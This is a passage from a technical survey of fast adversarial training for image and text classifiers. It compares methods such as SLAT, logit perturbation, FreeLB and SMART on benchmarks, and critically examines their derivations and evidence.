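| Pan's guarded method | 1 | 50.45% | 63 min |
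| PGD | several | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | several | 50.5% | 117 min |

LIET removes information about the label from the attack, and NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, so the 37.3% for plain FGSM measures the network before it collapsed. The PGD row without weight averaging is a poor baseline for the fast methods, since averaging alone adds six points.

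Pan's method has the best single-step result on CIFAR-10 and practically equals averaged PGD in a little over half the time. It also leads on CIFAR-100, with 27.2% against 26.9% for averaged PGD, and on Tiny-ImageNet, with 20.5% against 19.8%. The guard explains only part of these results, because it never acted on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet and acted in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs. Without it, though, two of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Four runs are too few to show that the method is safe, since Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

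Pan's comparison does not include SORA, which has stronger evidence on difficult data. SORA scores 35.5% on PathMNIST, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM, a widely used version of random-start FGSM with larger noise. The evidence favors Pan's method for CIFAR-sized photographs and SORA for unfamiliar datasets, since SORA used the same settings on every dataset.

The results of 2019 to 2021 are outdated by these standards. Wong and colleagues measured their 46.1% with PGD alone. The benchmark's version of their method averages 43.1% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. The best single-step methods now score about seven points higher than that average.

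All of these figures are far below the 75.28% that Bunzel reported for the most robust model on the public RobustBench leaderboard. Pan and Yao note that leading entries use different architectures and training schedules, and increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. The 25-point gap therefore cannot measure the benefit of training with a multi-step attack. With the same network and data, the best single-step and multi-step results on CIFAR-10 differ by less than a tenth of a point.

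## Fast training with perturbed hidden layers and logits, 2021 onward

By 2020, single-step training on altered pixels was fast, but the network's robustness could collapse, and preventing this with gradient alignment used up much of the time saved. Two methods published in 2021 were designed to keep the speed by perturbing values inside the network. The first perturbs the input and some early hidden layers together, and networks trained this way kept much of their robustness under strong attacks on three datasets. The second perturbs only the logits, the network's final scores, and needs no gradient to do so, but the evidence that it makes networks robust is much weaker.

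### One backward pass, several perturbations

Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, call their method SLAT, for single-step latent adversarial training. It handles each batch as follows:

1. Run the unaltered images forward and the loss backward. On its way to the pixels, the backward pass computes the gradient at every hidden layer.
2. At the input and at each chosen hidden layer k, turn the gradient into a perturbation: δₖ = ηₖ · sign(∇ₖL). Here ∇ₖL is the gradient of the loss at layer k, and ηₖ is that layer's step size.
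3. Run the images forward again. Add δ₀ to the pixels, and at each chosen layer add δₖ to the features that arrive there.
4. Run the backward pass and update the weights.

SLAT takes hardly any longer than plain FGSM training, which needs the same two passes. All the perturbations come from the first backward pass, so the perturbation for a deeper layer does not account for the shift that perturbing earlier layers causes there.

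Two groups had published similar variants in 2018. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa perturbed hidden layers with gradients stored from the previous batch, and You and colleagues perturbed both the input and the hidden layers. Both groups mainly wanted better clean accuracy, whereas Park and Lee wanted to prevent catastrophic overfitting and tested their networks with much stronger attacks than FGSM.

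### The extra term in the loss

SLAT's effect on the loss has a simple form if the perturbations are small. A change δₖ at layer k moves the last hidden layer by about Jₖδₖ, where the matrix Jₖ holds the derivatives of the last hidden features with respect to the features at layer k. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the last hidden layer. The perturbations together then raise the loss by about

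Σ g · (Jₖδₖ) = Σ (Jₖᵀg) · δₖ = Σ ∇ₖL · δₖ

The last step is the chain rule, the same calculation that backpropagation performs. Since δₖ is ηₖ times the sign of ∇ₖL, each product adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. That sum is the L1 norm, ‖∇ₖL‖₁, and so

perturbed loss ≈ L + Σ ηₖ · ‖∇ₖL‖₁

Training on the perturbed images therefore penalises large gradients at the input and at every chosen layer. FGSM training has only the input term.

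In the two-feature network from the first section, the formula is exact if the margin replaces the loss. The margin's gradient is (1.2, −1.8) at the input and (1, −0.8) at the hidden layer, with L1 norms of 3 and 1.8. With a step size of 0.1 at both, SLAT lowers the margin by 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.48, from 0.4 to −0.08. FGSM alone would lower it only to 0.1.

The hidden terms also bring back an old problem, which is that the network can weaken the effect of a perturbation by rescaling its features. If training doubles the features and halves the outgoing weights, the hidden gradient shrinks to (0.5, −0.4), and the margin under SLAT rises from −0.08 to 0.01. Park and Lee used the same step size, 8/255, for the pixels and for every chosen layer, whatever the scale of the features, because it had worked well in preliminary tests.

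After training, the L1 norms were lower in SLAT networks than in networks trained by other methods, both at the input and at the perturbed layers. Pixels have a fixed scale, so rescaled features cannot explain the difference at the input. Rescaling might explain part of the difference at the hidden layers, and measuring the features' size would have settled the question.

### Do small gradients make the loss straighter?

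FGSM fails when the loss is far from a straight line within the radius. Park and Lee argue that SLAT prevents this because small gradients at the hidden layers bring the loss closer to its straight-line approximation. For a small shift ε of the features, the error of that approximation is mainly a curvature term, εᵀHε (up to a factor of ½). The Hessian H holds all the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient changes as the features move. Computing H for a large network is impractical, so they replace it with the outer product of the gradient with itself, ∇∇ᵀ. This gives

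εᵀHε ≈ (ε · ∇)² ≤ ‖ε‖₂² · ‖∇‖₂² ≤ ‖ε‖₂² · ‖∇‖₁²

The first step is much weaker than the rest. If it held, a small L1 norm would guarantee low curvature, because both inequalities are correct.

On the curve from the previous section, the outer product gets both the size and the sign of the second derivative wrong. The margin was 0.5 − 4t + 4t², and FGSM failed because the margin fell and then rose again within the radius. If the loss is the negative of the margin, its slope is 4 − 8t and its second derivative is −8 everywhere. The outer product, which in one dimension is the square of the slope, is 16 at t = 0 and zero at t = 0.5. Because an outer product can never be negative, it can only describe a loss that curves upwards, whereas single-step attacks overshoot when the loss rises and then bends back down.

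The approximation does better for a classifier with two labels if no ReLU switches on or off. The margin is then a linear function of the features, with some gradient w. If p is the probability of the right label, the cross-entropy loss has

true Hessian = p(1 − p) · wwᵀ

outer product = (1 − p)² · wwᵀ

The true curvature and the outer-product estimate have the same direction and are equal at p = 0.5. The true curvature is nine times the estimate at p = 0.9 and 99 times at p = 0.99. Even in this favourable case, the outer product greatly underestimates the curvature around images that the network classifies confidently.

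The most serious problem concerns the direction of the gradient. Teymourian and colleagues derived a formula for how far a gradient g turns after a small step of size α in a direction v:

1 − cos ≈ (α²/2) · ‖part of Hv at right angles to g‖² / ‖g‖²

Their warning signal for a collapse, PertAlign, is this cosine measured at the input. If H is ggᵀ, then Hv equals (g · v)g, which points along g. Its component perpendicular to g is zero, so the gradient never turns. The approximation therefore rules out the change in direction that precedes a collapse. The formula also divides by ‖g‖², so if training shrinks the gradient without changing the curvature, the gradient's direction becomes less stable.

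The derivation therefore does not explain why SLAT works, but the observations behind it are sound. Park and Lee plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 images and found that it was almost perfectly linear along the attack direction for models trained with SLAT, but highly curved for models trained with plain or random-start FGSM. They also tracked gradient alignment, which dropped suddenly in the runs that lost their robustness.

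Another explanation is that the hidden perturbations help by adding variety, as random starts do at the input. Adding random noise of the same size to the same hidden layers would have tested this. Park and Lee did not run such a control, although both You and colleagues and Kumari and colleagues had.

Their small demonstration with two-dimensional data has a similar gap. They drew points from two Gaussian clouds so that one coordinate separated the classes robustly and the other was informative but easy to attack. A two-layer network trained with FGSM still relied on the fragile coordinate, while one trained with SLAT relied more on the robust one. Both methods used a step of 0.1, but SLAT applied it at two layers, so its total perturbation was stronger, and FGSM with a larger step might have had the same effect.

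### Results on three datasets

Park and Lee retrained all the competing methods on the same architecture, a WideResNet-28-10, with a pixel radius of 8/255. Most runs lasted 30 epochs. SLAT perturbed the input and two early hidden layers. FGSM with checkpoints searches for a suitable step size instead of always taking the full step.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, minutes | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
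|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383 | 26.00% | 18.78% |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.88% | 46.22% | 298 | 24.07% | 18.34% |
| SLAT | 85.91% | 44.62% | 105 | 23.02% | 16.38% |
| Free | 76.57% | 41.02% | 119 | 18.67% | 6.06% |
| FGSM with checkpoints | 89.32% | 39.38% | 121 | 0.09% | 5.26% |
| Random-start FGSM | 90.76% | 0.44% | 100 | 0.00% | 8.41% |
| Plain FGSM | 87.42% | 0.00% | 101 | 0.00% | 6.63% |

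On CIFAR-10, SLAT took 4% longer to train than plain FGSM and reached 44.62% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM's robust accuracy collapsed completely. PGD was 4.0 percentage points more robust than SLAT but took 3.7 times as long, and gradient alignment was 1.6 points more robust but took 2.8 times as long. SLAT was the most accurate of the three on clean images.

The pattern held on the harder datasets. SLAT trailed PGD by 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet, where training took 13 hours, compared with 52 for PGD. SLAT's accuracy under AutoAttack on Tiny ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.16 points between runs, compared with more than nine for both plain and random-start FGSM, which evidently collapsed in some runs but not in others.

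Some of the baseline results should be read with caution. Random-start FGSM reached about 46% accuracy under PGD in its original paper. Park and Lee reproduced that robustness with the original settings, but the method collapsed when they extended training to 30 epochs. The longer run is a fair test of reliability, but it doesn't show the method's best result. Gradient alignment also collapsed at its published penalty strength of 0.2, so Park and Lee tried five values and kept 1.0.

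YOPO, which reuses one full gradient for several attack steps on the first layer, reached only 34.2% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, far below the 48.0% its inventors reported and the 44.7% Andriushchenko and Flammarion list. Its mean clean accuracy is the same to two decimals on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and so is its mean AutoAttack accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain SLAT's own results. SLAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 47.06% under PGD to 44.62% under AutoAttack, an ordinary drop. Park and Lee also compared the network's scores under FGSM with and without a small random step beforehand. The two sets of scores should differ widely if a sharply curved loss is hiding adversarial examples, but they differed less than in FGSM training.

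Two further tests on CIFAR-10 isolate the effect of the hidden perturbations. Shrinking the FGSM step by a tenth, with no hidden perturbation, gave only 3.09% accuracy under PGD, so a weaker input attack does not prevent the collapse. Adding hidden perturbations to random-start FGSM raised its accuracy from 3.90% to 44.95%, slightly below SLAT's 47.06%. Park and Lee attribute the shortfall to computing the hidden perturbations from the original image but applying them to the randomly shifted one.

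### Early layers work and late layers fail

The first stage of a WideResNet is a single convolution, and the other three are groups of blocks. Park and Lee varied which stages' outputs they perturbed, but they always perturbed the input.

| Hidden perturbation after | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 2 (SLAT) | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% |
| Stages 3 and 4 | 84.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
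| All four stages | 81.41% | 47.3% | 43.58% |

When only the late stages were perturbed, the network collapsed as it does under plain FGSM. Perturbing all four stages prevented the collapse but lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by about one point. Part of that drop may come from the underfitting that Goodfellow and colleagues saw when they perturbed the last hidden layer.

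The gradient penalty offers a partial explanation. A perturbation at one layer constrains only the sub-network after it. If the perturbations start at stage 3, only the input attack constrains the earlier layers, and that attack is ordinary FGSM, which is the part that fails. An early perturbation constrains almost the whole network. Park and Lee similarly conjecture that training mainly needs to restore local linearity in the early sub-networks, which contain the later ones.

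Other studies linked the collapse largely to the early layers. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at a radius of 16/255 and tracked it through a collapse. They randomly perturbed the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the loss changed. At peak robustness, the early layers were less sensitive than the late ones. As the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first, and by the end they were the most distorted, while the late layers had changed relatively little. The largest singular values of the early layers' weights, which measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input, nearly tripled.

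They then removed weights from the collapsed network. Deleting the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers cut accuracy under FGSM by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Deleting small weights had almost no effect, and deleting large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect than deleting them from the first five. The large early weights account for much of the false robustness to FGSM. But accuracy under PGD recovered very little, so the experiment doesn't show that these weights alone caused the loss of real robustness.

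Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an even smaller network, a classifier with a single convolutional layer of four filters, using FGSM at a radius of 10/255. It collapsed around epoch 6, in the same way as a deep network. In two of the three colour channels, one of the four filters had turned into a Laplace filter, which responds to differences between neighbouring pixels and so amplifies noise. That filter grew much larger after the collapse. Slight random noise in the image changed its output drastically but hardly affected the outputs of the other three. A collapse therefore doesn't require a deep network, since a single filter applied directly to the pixels can be enough.

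This suggests restraining the first layer directly. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) penalizes the difference between the first convolution's outputs for a clean image and its attacked version. The penalty reliably prevented the collapse at strengths between 6 and 12. SLAT's first hidden perturbation acts after that convolution, so it restrains the filters only indirectly.

Lin and colleagues built a remedy that resembles SLAT, although it changes the weights and leaves the features alone. In the same backward pass that supplies the pixel attack, it computes a harmful change to each layer's weights, and the network then trains with both changes in place. Shifting a layer's weights by ν shifts its output by ν times the incoming features, so this too perturbs the hidden layers, with one shared ν for the whole batch. The strength for layer l of L is

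β · ( 1 − (ln l / ln(L + 1))^0.3 )

In a network with 17 such layers, the change to the second layer is about 35% as strong as the change to the first. The figure is about 16% for the fifth layer and less than 1% for the last.

With this addition, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 reached 41.24% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of zero, and training took 7% longer. At the larger radius of 16/255, random-start FGSM rose from zero to 15.69%. Changing only the first layer's weights failed to prevent the shortcuts, and changing all layers equally lowered clean accuracy substantially. This drop matches SLAT's layer test, so the accuracy loss from late perturbations is less likely to be specific to one network. The method needs careful tuning because β ranges from 0.001 to 0.48 depending on the radius and the starting method.

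The collapse may well start in the early layers, but repairing those layers alone does not undo it. Zhao and colleagues took networks that had collapsed under random-start FGSM, fine-tuned them for one epoch on clean images and then returned to fast adversarial training. When they fine-tuned only the first few layers, all three runs ended without robustness. All three runs stayed stable when they fine-tuned the whole network, and also when they replaced the first few layers with fresh random weights, froze them and fine-tuned the rest. With a different version of FGSM training, however, replacing and freezing the first few layers worked in only one run of three.

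SLAT works best at early layers, whereas the latent adversarial training of Kumari and colleagues in 2019 worked best at deep layers of a CIFAR-10 network, but the two methods solve different problems. Kumari and colleagues started from a network that PGD training had already made robust and kept the multi-step input attack, so they had no collapse to prevent and could concentrate on the weakest sub-networks. SLAT trains from scratch with a single step and has to stop the early layers from distorting. Kumari and colleagues gained little from a single-step hidden attack, but they tried it only at a deep layer. In 2024, Casper and colleagues searched across layers for where to apply multi-step latent attacks to image classifiers and also chose a deep layer, the first after all the convolutions.

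### SLAT next to newer methods

The large comparisons of fast training have left out SLAT. Lin and colleagues list it among methods that aim at local linearity but do not test it, and Zhao and colleagues do not include it in their comparison. Pan and Yao retrained more than twenty methods in 2026, none of which perturbs hidden features. Recent remedies tend to work on the pixels, the outputs or the weights.

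Park and Lee's comparison and Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark both include gradient alignment, which allows a rough comparison between SLAT and a newer method. In Park and Lee's comparison, gradient alignment beat SLAT by 1.6 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In the benchmark, it reached 48.0% in 94 minutes, while prior-guided initialisation, the 2022 method that starts each pixel attack from an earlier perturbation, reached 49.9% in 44 minutes. Prior-guided initialisation also beat gradient alignment on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. If these differences carried over to a common set-up, SLAT would be about 3.5 points behind a newer method of similar speed. That estimate could easily be off by a point or two, because the two studies used different networks and Pan and Yao also applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method.

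SLAT's high clean accuracy is no longer unusual either. GAT, a single-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, used a smaller network than SLAT's and reached 85.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.15% under AutoAttack in the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, however, GAT's clean accuracy was 65.5% and its robust accuracy only 22.1%.

SLAT only has to keep the perturbations for the current batch, which is a practical advantage over methods that store old ones. One such method, prior-guided initialisation, needed 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny ImageNet, about four times as much as plain FGSM. Weight averaging improved PGD training and might also improve SLAT.

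### Making the top two logits equal

A classifier's logits are the scores it computes for each label before turning them into probabilities. Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021) wanted to avoid the attack's backward pass altogether, so in *Towards Speeding up Adversarial Training in Latent Spaces* they perturb only the logits, where a formula can replace it.

Let z_y be the logit of the right label, and assume that it is the highest. Let z_s be the second highest. The smallest change that makes the classifier waver is the one that brings these two level, so Qian and colleagues solve

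minimise Δ_y² + Δ_s² subject to z_y + Δ_y = z_s + Δ_s

The constraint fixes the difference Δ_s − Δ_y at z_y − z_s. Two numbers with a fixed difference have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal and opposite, and therefore

Δ_y = −(z_y − z_s)/2

Δ_s = +(z_y − z_s)/2

All other logits stay the same. If the top two logits are 4 and 3, both become 3.5. If these are the only two labels, the probability of the right one drops from 73% to 50%, and the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69. The change moves the example exactly to the decision boundary. Pixel attacks often push an image far beyond it, and Qian and colleagues credit this difference for their method's high clean accuracy.

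If the method applied the formula to every image, it would cancel even a lead of 20, which no small change to the picture could do. It therefore perturbs an image only if its lead z_y − z_s is below a threshold γ. To set γ, Qian and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network with FGSM. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, FGSM succeeded on 2,299 images with an average lead of 3.63 and failed on 6,883 images with an average lead of 11.85. They set γ to the first average. The method therefore perturbs an image with logits 4 and 3, but it skips roughly half of the images on which FGSM succeeded, because their lead is above the average.

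A radius of 0.01 is about 2.6/255. The pixel methods in the CIFAR-10 comparison trained with a radius of 16/255, about six times as large, so some of the gain in clean accuracy may come from training against a much weaker attack.

The threshold also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of them by four leaves every decision unchanged, but it turns 4 and 3 into 16 and 12. The lead grows from 1 to 4, so the image no longer qualifies. A network can therefore avoid the perturbation by enlarging its logits, just as networks with perturbed hidden layers can enlarge their features.

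### Whether the perturbation teaches anything

No weights come after the logits, so no later layer can learn to resist the perturbation. The method amounts to a change in the loss function. Its effect depends on whether gradients flow through Δ during training, which Qian and colleagues do not specify.

Suppose first that training treats Δ as a constant. With two labels and logits of 4 and 3, the ordinary gradient for the right logit is −0.27. At the perturbed values it is −0.5, so the update pushes the two logits apart almost twice as hard. This continues until the right logit's lead passes γ. When the lead is just above 3.63, the gradient is only about −0.03. In effect, the method trains the network to give every image a lead of at least γ, which is a sensible way to encourage larger margins.

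If gradients flow through Δ, the two perturbed logits both equal (z_y + z_s)/2, whatever z_y and z_s are. With two labels, the loss is always 0.69, so its gradient is zero and the image contributes nothing to training. With more labels, training would raise the top two logits together relative to the rest but would never separate them.

Qian and colleagues used PyTorch, a software library that lets gradients flow through such a calculation unless the programmer blocks them. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know whether they blocked the gradients, but their published algorithm includes no such step. Their reported clean accuracy suggests they did, since training could hardly have separated similar classes otherwise.

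The algorithm also treats the highest logit as the correct one. If the network is wrong and the right label comes second, the perturbation raises the right logit and lowers the wrong one, which makes training on that image easier. With logits of 3 for the right label and 4 for the wrong one, the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.69.

### A third of the time, and a weak test

On CIFAR-10, the logit method trained a ResNet-18 in 2.86 minutes, compared with 7.73 minutes for random-start FGSM, which Qian and colleagues call "Fast", and 17.37 minutes for PGD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training AlexNet took 4.25, 15.59 and 53.45 hours respectively. The logit method therefore took 37% and 27% as long as random-start FGSM, which matches the claim that it takes about a third of the time. The logit method needs one pass per update and random-start FGSM needs two, which would explain only a halving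 of the time. Qian and colleagues do not explain the rest of the reduction.

Robustness is much less certain, because all the attacks were made against other networks. Qian and colleagues ran one-step and multi-step attacks on an ordinarily trained VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for ImageNet, then showed the altered images to the networks under test. They didn't run AutoAttack or any attack that used the gradients of the networks under test. Images made to fool one network often fail against another, so a transfer test alone is weak evidence of how a network would fare against an attacker who can compute its gradients.

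On CIFAR-10 the logit method was 11 to 39 points more accurate on these images than ordinary training, but it fell 2 to 15 points behind the three pixel-based methods as the radius increased. On ImageNet it beat the pixel-based methods by about 7 to 10 points. FGSM, random-start FGSM and PGD training all did worse there than ordinary training, with PGD the worst. An attack strong enough to measure robustness should not produce that ranking. The transferred images probably fooled so few networks that the test mostly measured clean accuracy. The logit method's lead on clean ImageNet images was similar, at 8 to 11 points.

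Results at different thresholds also give reason to doubt that the logit perturbation is a good substitute for adversarial images. If it were, perturbing more images should have increased robustness more. On ImageNet, raising the threshold γ from 1.86 to 19.17 meant perturbing far more images, but accuracy on attacked images improved by only two points. On CIFAR-10, the largest improvement was 1.6 points, while clean accuracy varied by up to 5.9 points and was lower at higher thresholds.

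Qian and colleagues support the method with a theorem. It considers an image x that has an adversarial version x′ within the radius, and states that some adversarial set of logits z′ then exists with

‖z′ − z‖₂ ≤ c · ‖x′ − x‖₂

for some constant c. The existence of z′ is obvious, because the logits that the network computes for x′ already qualify. The inequality adds that a small change to the picture causes a limited change in the logits, as the Lipschitz bound for hidden layers also does.

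The method relies on the converse, that some permitted input could cause the change it makes to the logits. This assumption can fail in the two-feature network. The margin of 0.4 is well below either threshold, so the method would reduce it to zero. An input attack needs a radius of about 0.133 to do the same, so if the permitted radius is 0.1, no permitted input brings the two labels level.

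## Perturbed word embeddings in text classifiers, 2016 to 2022

Researchers who train image classifiers can perturb the pixels, the hidden features or both. A word cannot change by a small amount, so from 2016 researchers working with text perturbed word embeddings instead, first in recurrent networks and later in BERT-type models. Large generative language models, which can label a text from instructions in a prompt, have since replaced these classifiers for most purposes. Prompts still pass through an embedding layer, where some later attacks on chat models begin.

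Papers from this period often claim both that perturbing embeddings improves accuracy on ordinary text and that it helps a classifier resist attacks that swap words. The accuracy gains are well supported but mostly small, and the evidence on word swaps is contradictory.

### No small step from one word to the next

A text classifier receives each word as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Adding 0.01 to the entries produces a vector that doesn't represent any word. Any two words are also the same L2 distance apart, √2, so "good" is as far from "great" as from "bad", and no radius can separate harmless changes from harmful ones.

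A text classifier first looks up each word's embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers that a gradient step can change. If f is this lookup and g is the rest of the network, perturbing an embedding is latent perturbation at the earliest possible layer. As with other latent perturbations, the result may not correspond to a real input, and here the perturbed vector almost never matches the embedding of any word.

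Attacking the text itself requires a search. A sentence of m words with n substitutes for each has (n + 1)^m versions, as Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. Twenty words with five substitutes each give about 3.7 quadrillion versions. Barham and Feizi (2019) note in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* that the altered sentence must also read naturally and keep its label.

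### Normalised embeddings in a recurrent network

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the embeddings of an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Goodfellow had already seen image networks escape a hidden perturbation by scaling up their features. To prevent this, the researchers normalised the embedding v of every word:

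normalised v = (v − mean) / √variance

Normalisation uses the mean and variance of the embeddings over the whole vocabulary, weighted by word frequency. Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, equally common, with one-dimensional embeddings 1 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. If training doubles the embeddings to 2 and 6, the normalised values are still −1 and 1, and a perturbation of 0.5 still covers a quarter of the distance between the words. Without normalisation, it would cover only an eighth after the doubling.

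The attack joins all the embeddings in a text into one long vector s and takes a single step of length ε along the loss gradient g:

r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

A second version, virtual adversarial training, needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, and trains the model to predict the same probabilities with and without it. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the embeddings s are unperturbed, so its gradient there is also zero. The method therefore adds a small random vector to s before computing the gradient.

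The IMDB dataset has 25,000 labelled film reviews for training, 50,000 unlabelled ones and 25,000 for testing.

| Training | IMDB test error |
|---|---|
| Normalised embeddings, no perturbation | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, all reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial, labelled reviews | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial, all reviews | 5.91% |

With virtual adversarial training, the classifier made about 370 fewer mistakes than the baseline. Training with random noise and the same unlabelled reviews achieved roughly 40% of that gain, so the direction of the perturbation and the extra data both mattered. The error fell less on product reviews (from 6.24% to 5.54%) and encyclopedia articles (from 0.90% to 0.76%). On film-review snippets, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the loss on millions of unlabelled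 sentences had outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 labelled ones.

Adversarial training also changed which words had similar embeddings. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words play the same grammatical role. After the training, "bad" was the nineteenth-nearest.

Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only as a regulariser, not as a defence against attacks, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Later researchers tried to relate the perturbations to real words. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) builds each perturbation as a weighted sum of directions towards other words in the vocabulary. This restricts the perturbations only loosely, because thousands of such directions normally span the whole embedding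 space. Barham and Feizi used only the directions to nearby words and dropped the smallest perturbations, so that only a few words in a text changed.

### FreeLB

BERT is a transformer, a network in which each word's features draw on those of all the other words. It first learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a task with labelled examples. RoBERTa has the same design but learned from far more text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, brought Free adversarial training, which gets weight and input gradients from the same backward pass, to the fine-tuning of such models:

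1. Add a small random perturbation δ to the embeddings of the text.
2. Run one pass. It gives the gradients for both the weights and the embeddings.
3. Store the weight gradient. Move δ by a fixed distance along the embedding gradient, and shrink it if it is longer than ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until K passes are complete.
5. Update the weights once, using the average of the K stored gradients.

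FreeLB updates the weights only at the end, as YOPO does, and so avoids the outdated weights of Free training. Averaging over K perturbed copies resembles training on a batch K times as large, which is why the method is called "Free Large-Batch". It is free only in comparison with PGD, since three steps still take three times as many passes as ordinary fine-tuning.

If dropout switches off a different random set of features in each pass, every step attacks a different network. Zhu and colleagues switched off the same set in all K passes, which raised the score on CoLA, a test of how well a model judges whether sentences are grammatical, from 69.3 to 71.1.

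Ordinary fine-tuning of the large RoBERTa model scored 67.6 on CoLA. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, FreeLB raised accuracy from 85.6% to 88.1%. These scores are medians of five runs, and both datasets are small, with 8,500 training examples for CoLA and 2,500 for RTE. On MNLI, a similar task to RTE with 393,000 examples, accuracy improved only from 90.2% to 90.6%. On GLUE, a benchmark that combines nine such tasks, the overall test score rose with FreeLB from 78.3 to 79.4 for the smaller BERT model and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa. The FreeLB entry for RoBERTa combined seven models per task.

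Zhu and colleagues did not normalise the embeddings, so in principle a model could again reduce the effect of perturbations by scaling its embeddings up. They measured robustness only in embedding space, by how far a 2,000-step PGD attack could raise the loss. FreeLB models had the smallest median increase on all three tasks tested. This attacker is strictly stronger than one who edits text, as the paper claims, only if the radius is large enough to reach the embeddings of substitute words, and a small ball around "good" may contain no other word.

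### Smoothness penalties and random noise

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss and added a penalty in the manner of virtual adversarial training:

λ · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D( f(x + δ), f(x) )

Here x stands for the embeddings, f for the predicted probabilities and D for a symmetric form of the KL divergence. The perturbation could change each embedding entry by at most 0.00001. A separate penalty kept the predictions close to those made with a moving average of earlier weights.

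SMART raised the smaller BERT model's accuracy on RTE from 63.5% to 71.2%, and to 70.8% without the adversarial penalty. The adversarial penalty mattered more on MNLI, where accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6% with both penalties but only to 84.8% without the adversarial one.

In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), Liu, Cheng and colleagues applied almost the same adversarial penalty during pre-training, a method they called ALUM. They trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps and then with the penalty for another 500,000. Each step with the penalty took about 1.5 times as long as a normal one. The score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, rose from 88.5 to 90.8. A control trained normally for the same total time reached 89.6, so nearly half of the gain came from training longer.

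Both groups also reported better robustness, but they tested it on fixed collections of difficult examples. In one collection, where each passage contains an added distracting sentence, ALUM raised BERT's score from 54.0 to 60.4, while the longer-training control scored 56.2. This shows a real improvement on hard text, but it is much weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker who searches for the words that fool one particular model.

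Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced the attack with random noise and kept the penalty on changed predictions, which removes the extra backward pass. With RoBERTa, the noise version matched SMART's 91.1% on MNLI and scored 71.2 on CoLA, against 70.6 for SMART and 71.1 for FreeLB. The comparison with FreeLB favors the noise version, because it uses the best of ten runs for noise and the median of five for FreeLB. Even so, random noise did far better here than in the hidden layers of image classifiers, where it had little effect. Much of the accuracy gain on text may come from keeping predictions stable under any small change.

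### Perturbing attention

In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2020) moved the perturbation from word embeddings to attention scores, which are computed deeper in the network. Their recurrent classifiers give every word a score, turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combine the words' hidden features using those weights. The attack takes one gradient step on the scores. A variant builds the perturbation from the differences between the scores in a sentence.

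| Training | SST | IMDB | Attention match, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 88.8 | 0.65 |
| Word embeddings perturbed | 79.6 | 89.7 | 0.65 |
| Attention, random noise | 81.9 | 89.8 | 0.53 |
| Attention, adversarial | 81.7 | 90.0 | 0.85 |
| Attention, adversarial differences | 82.2 | 90.2 | 0.88 |

SST is a set of film-review sentences, and the first two columns give F1 scores, a measure of classification quality. The last column gives the correlation between a word's attention weight and its importance as measured by gradients. Random noise achieved about nine tenths of the best gain on SST, so the adversarial direction added little there. But it clearly made the attention weights match the gradients much better.

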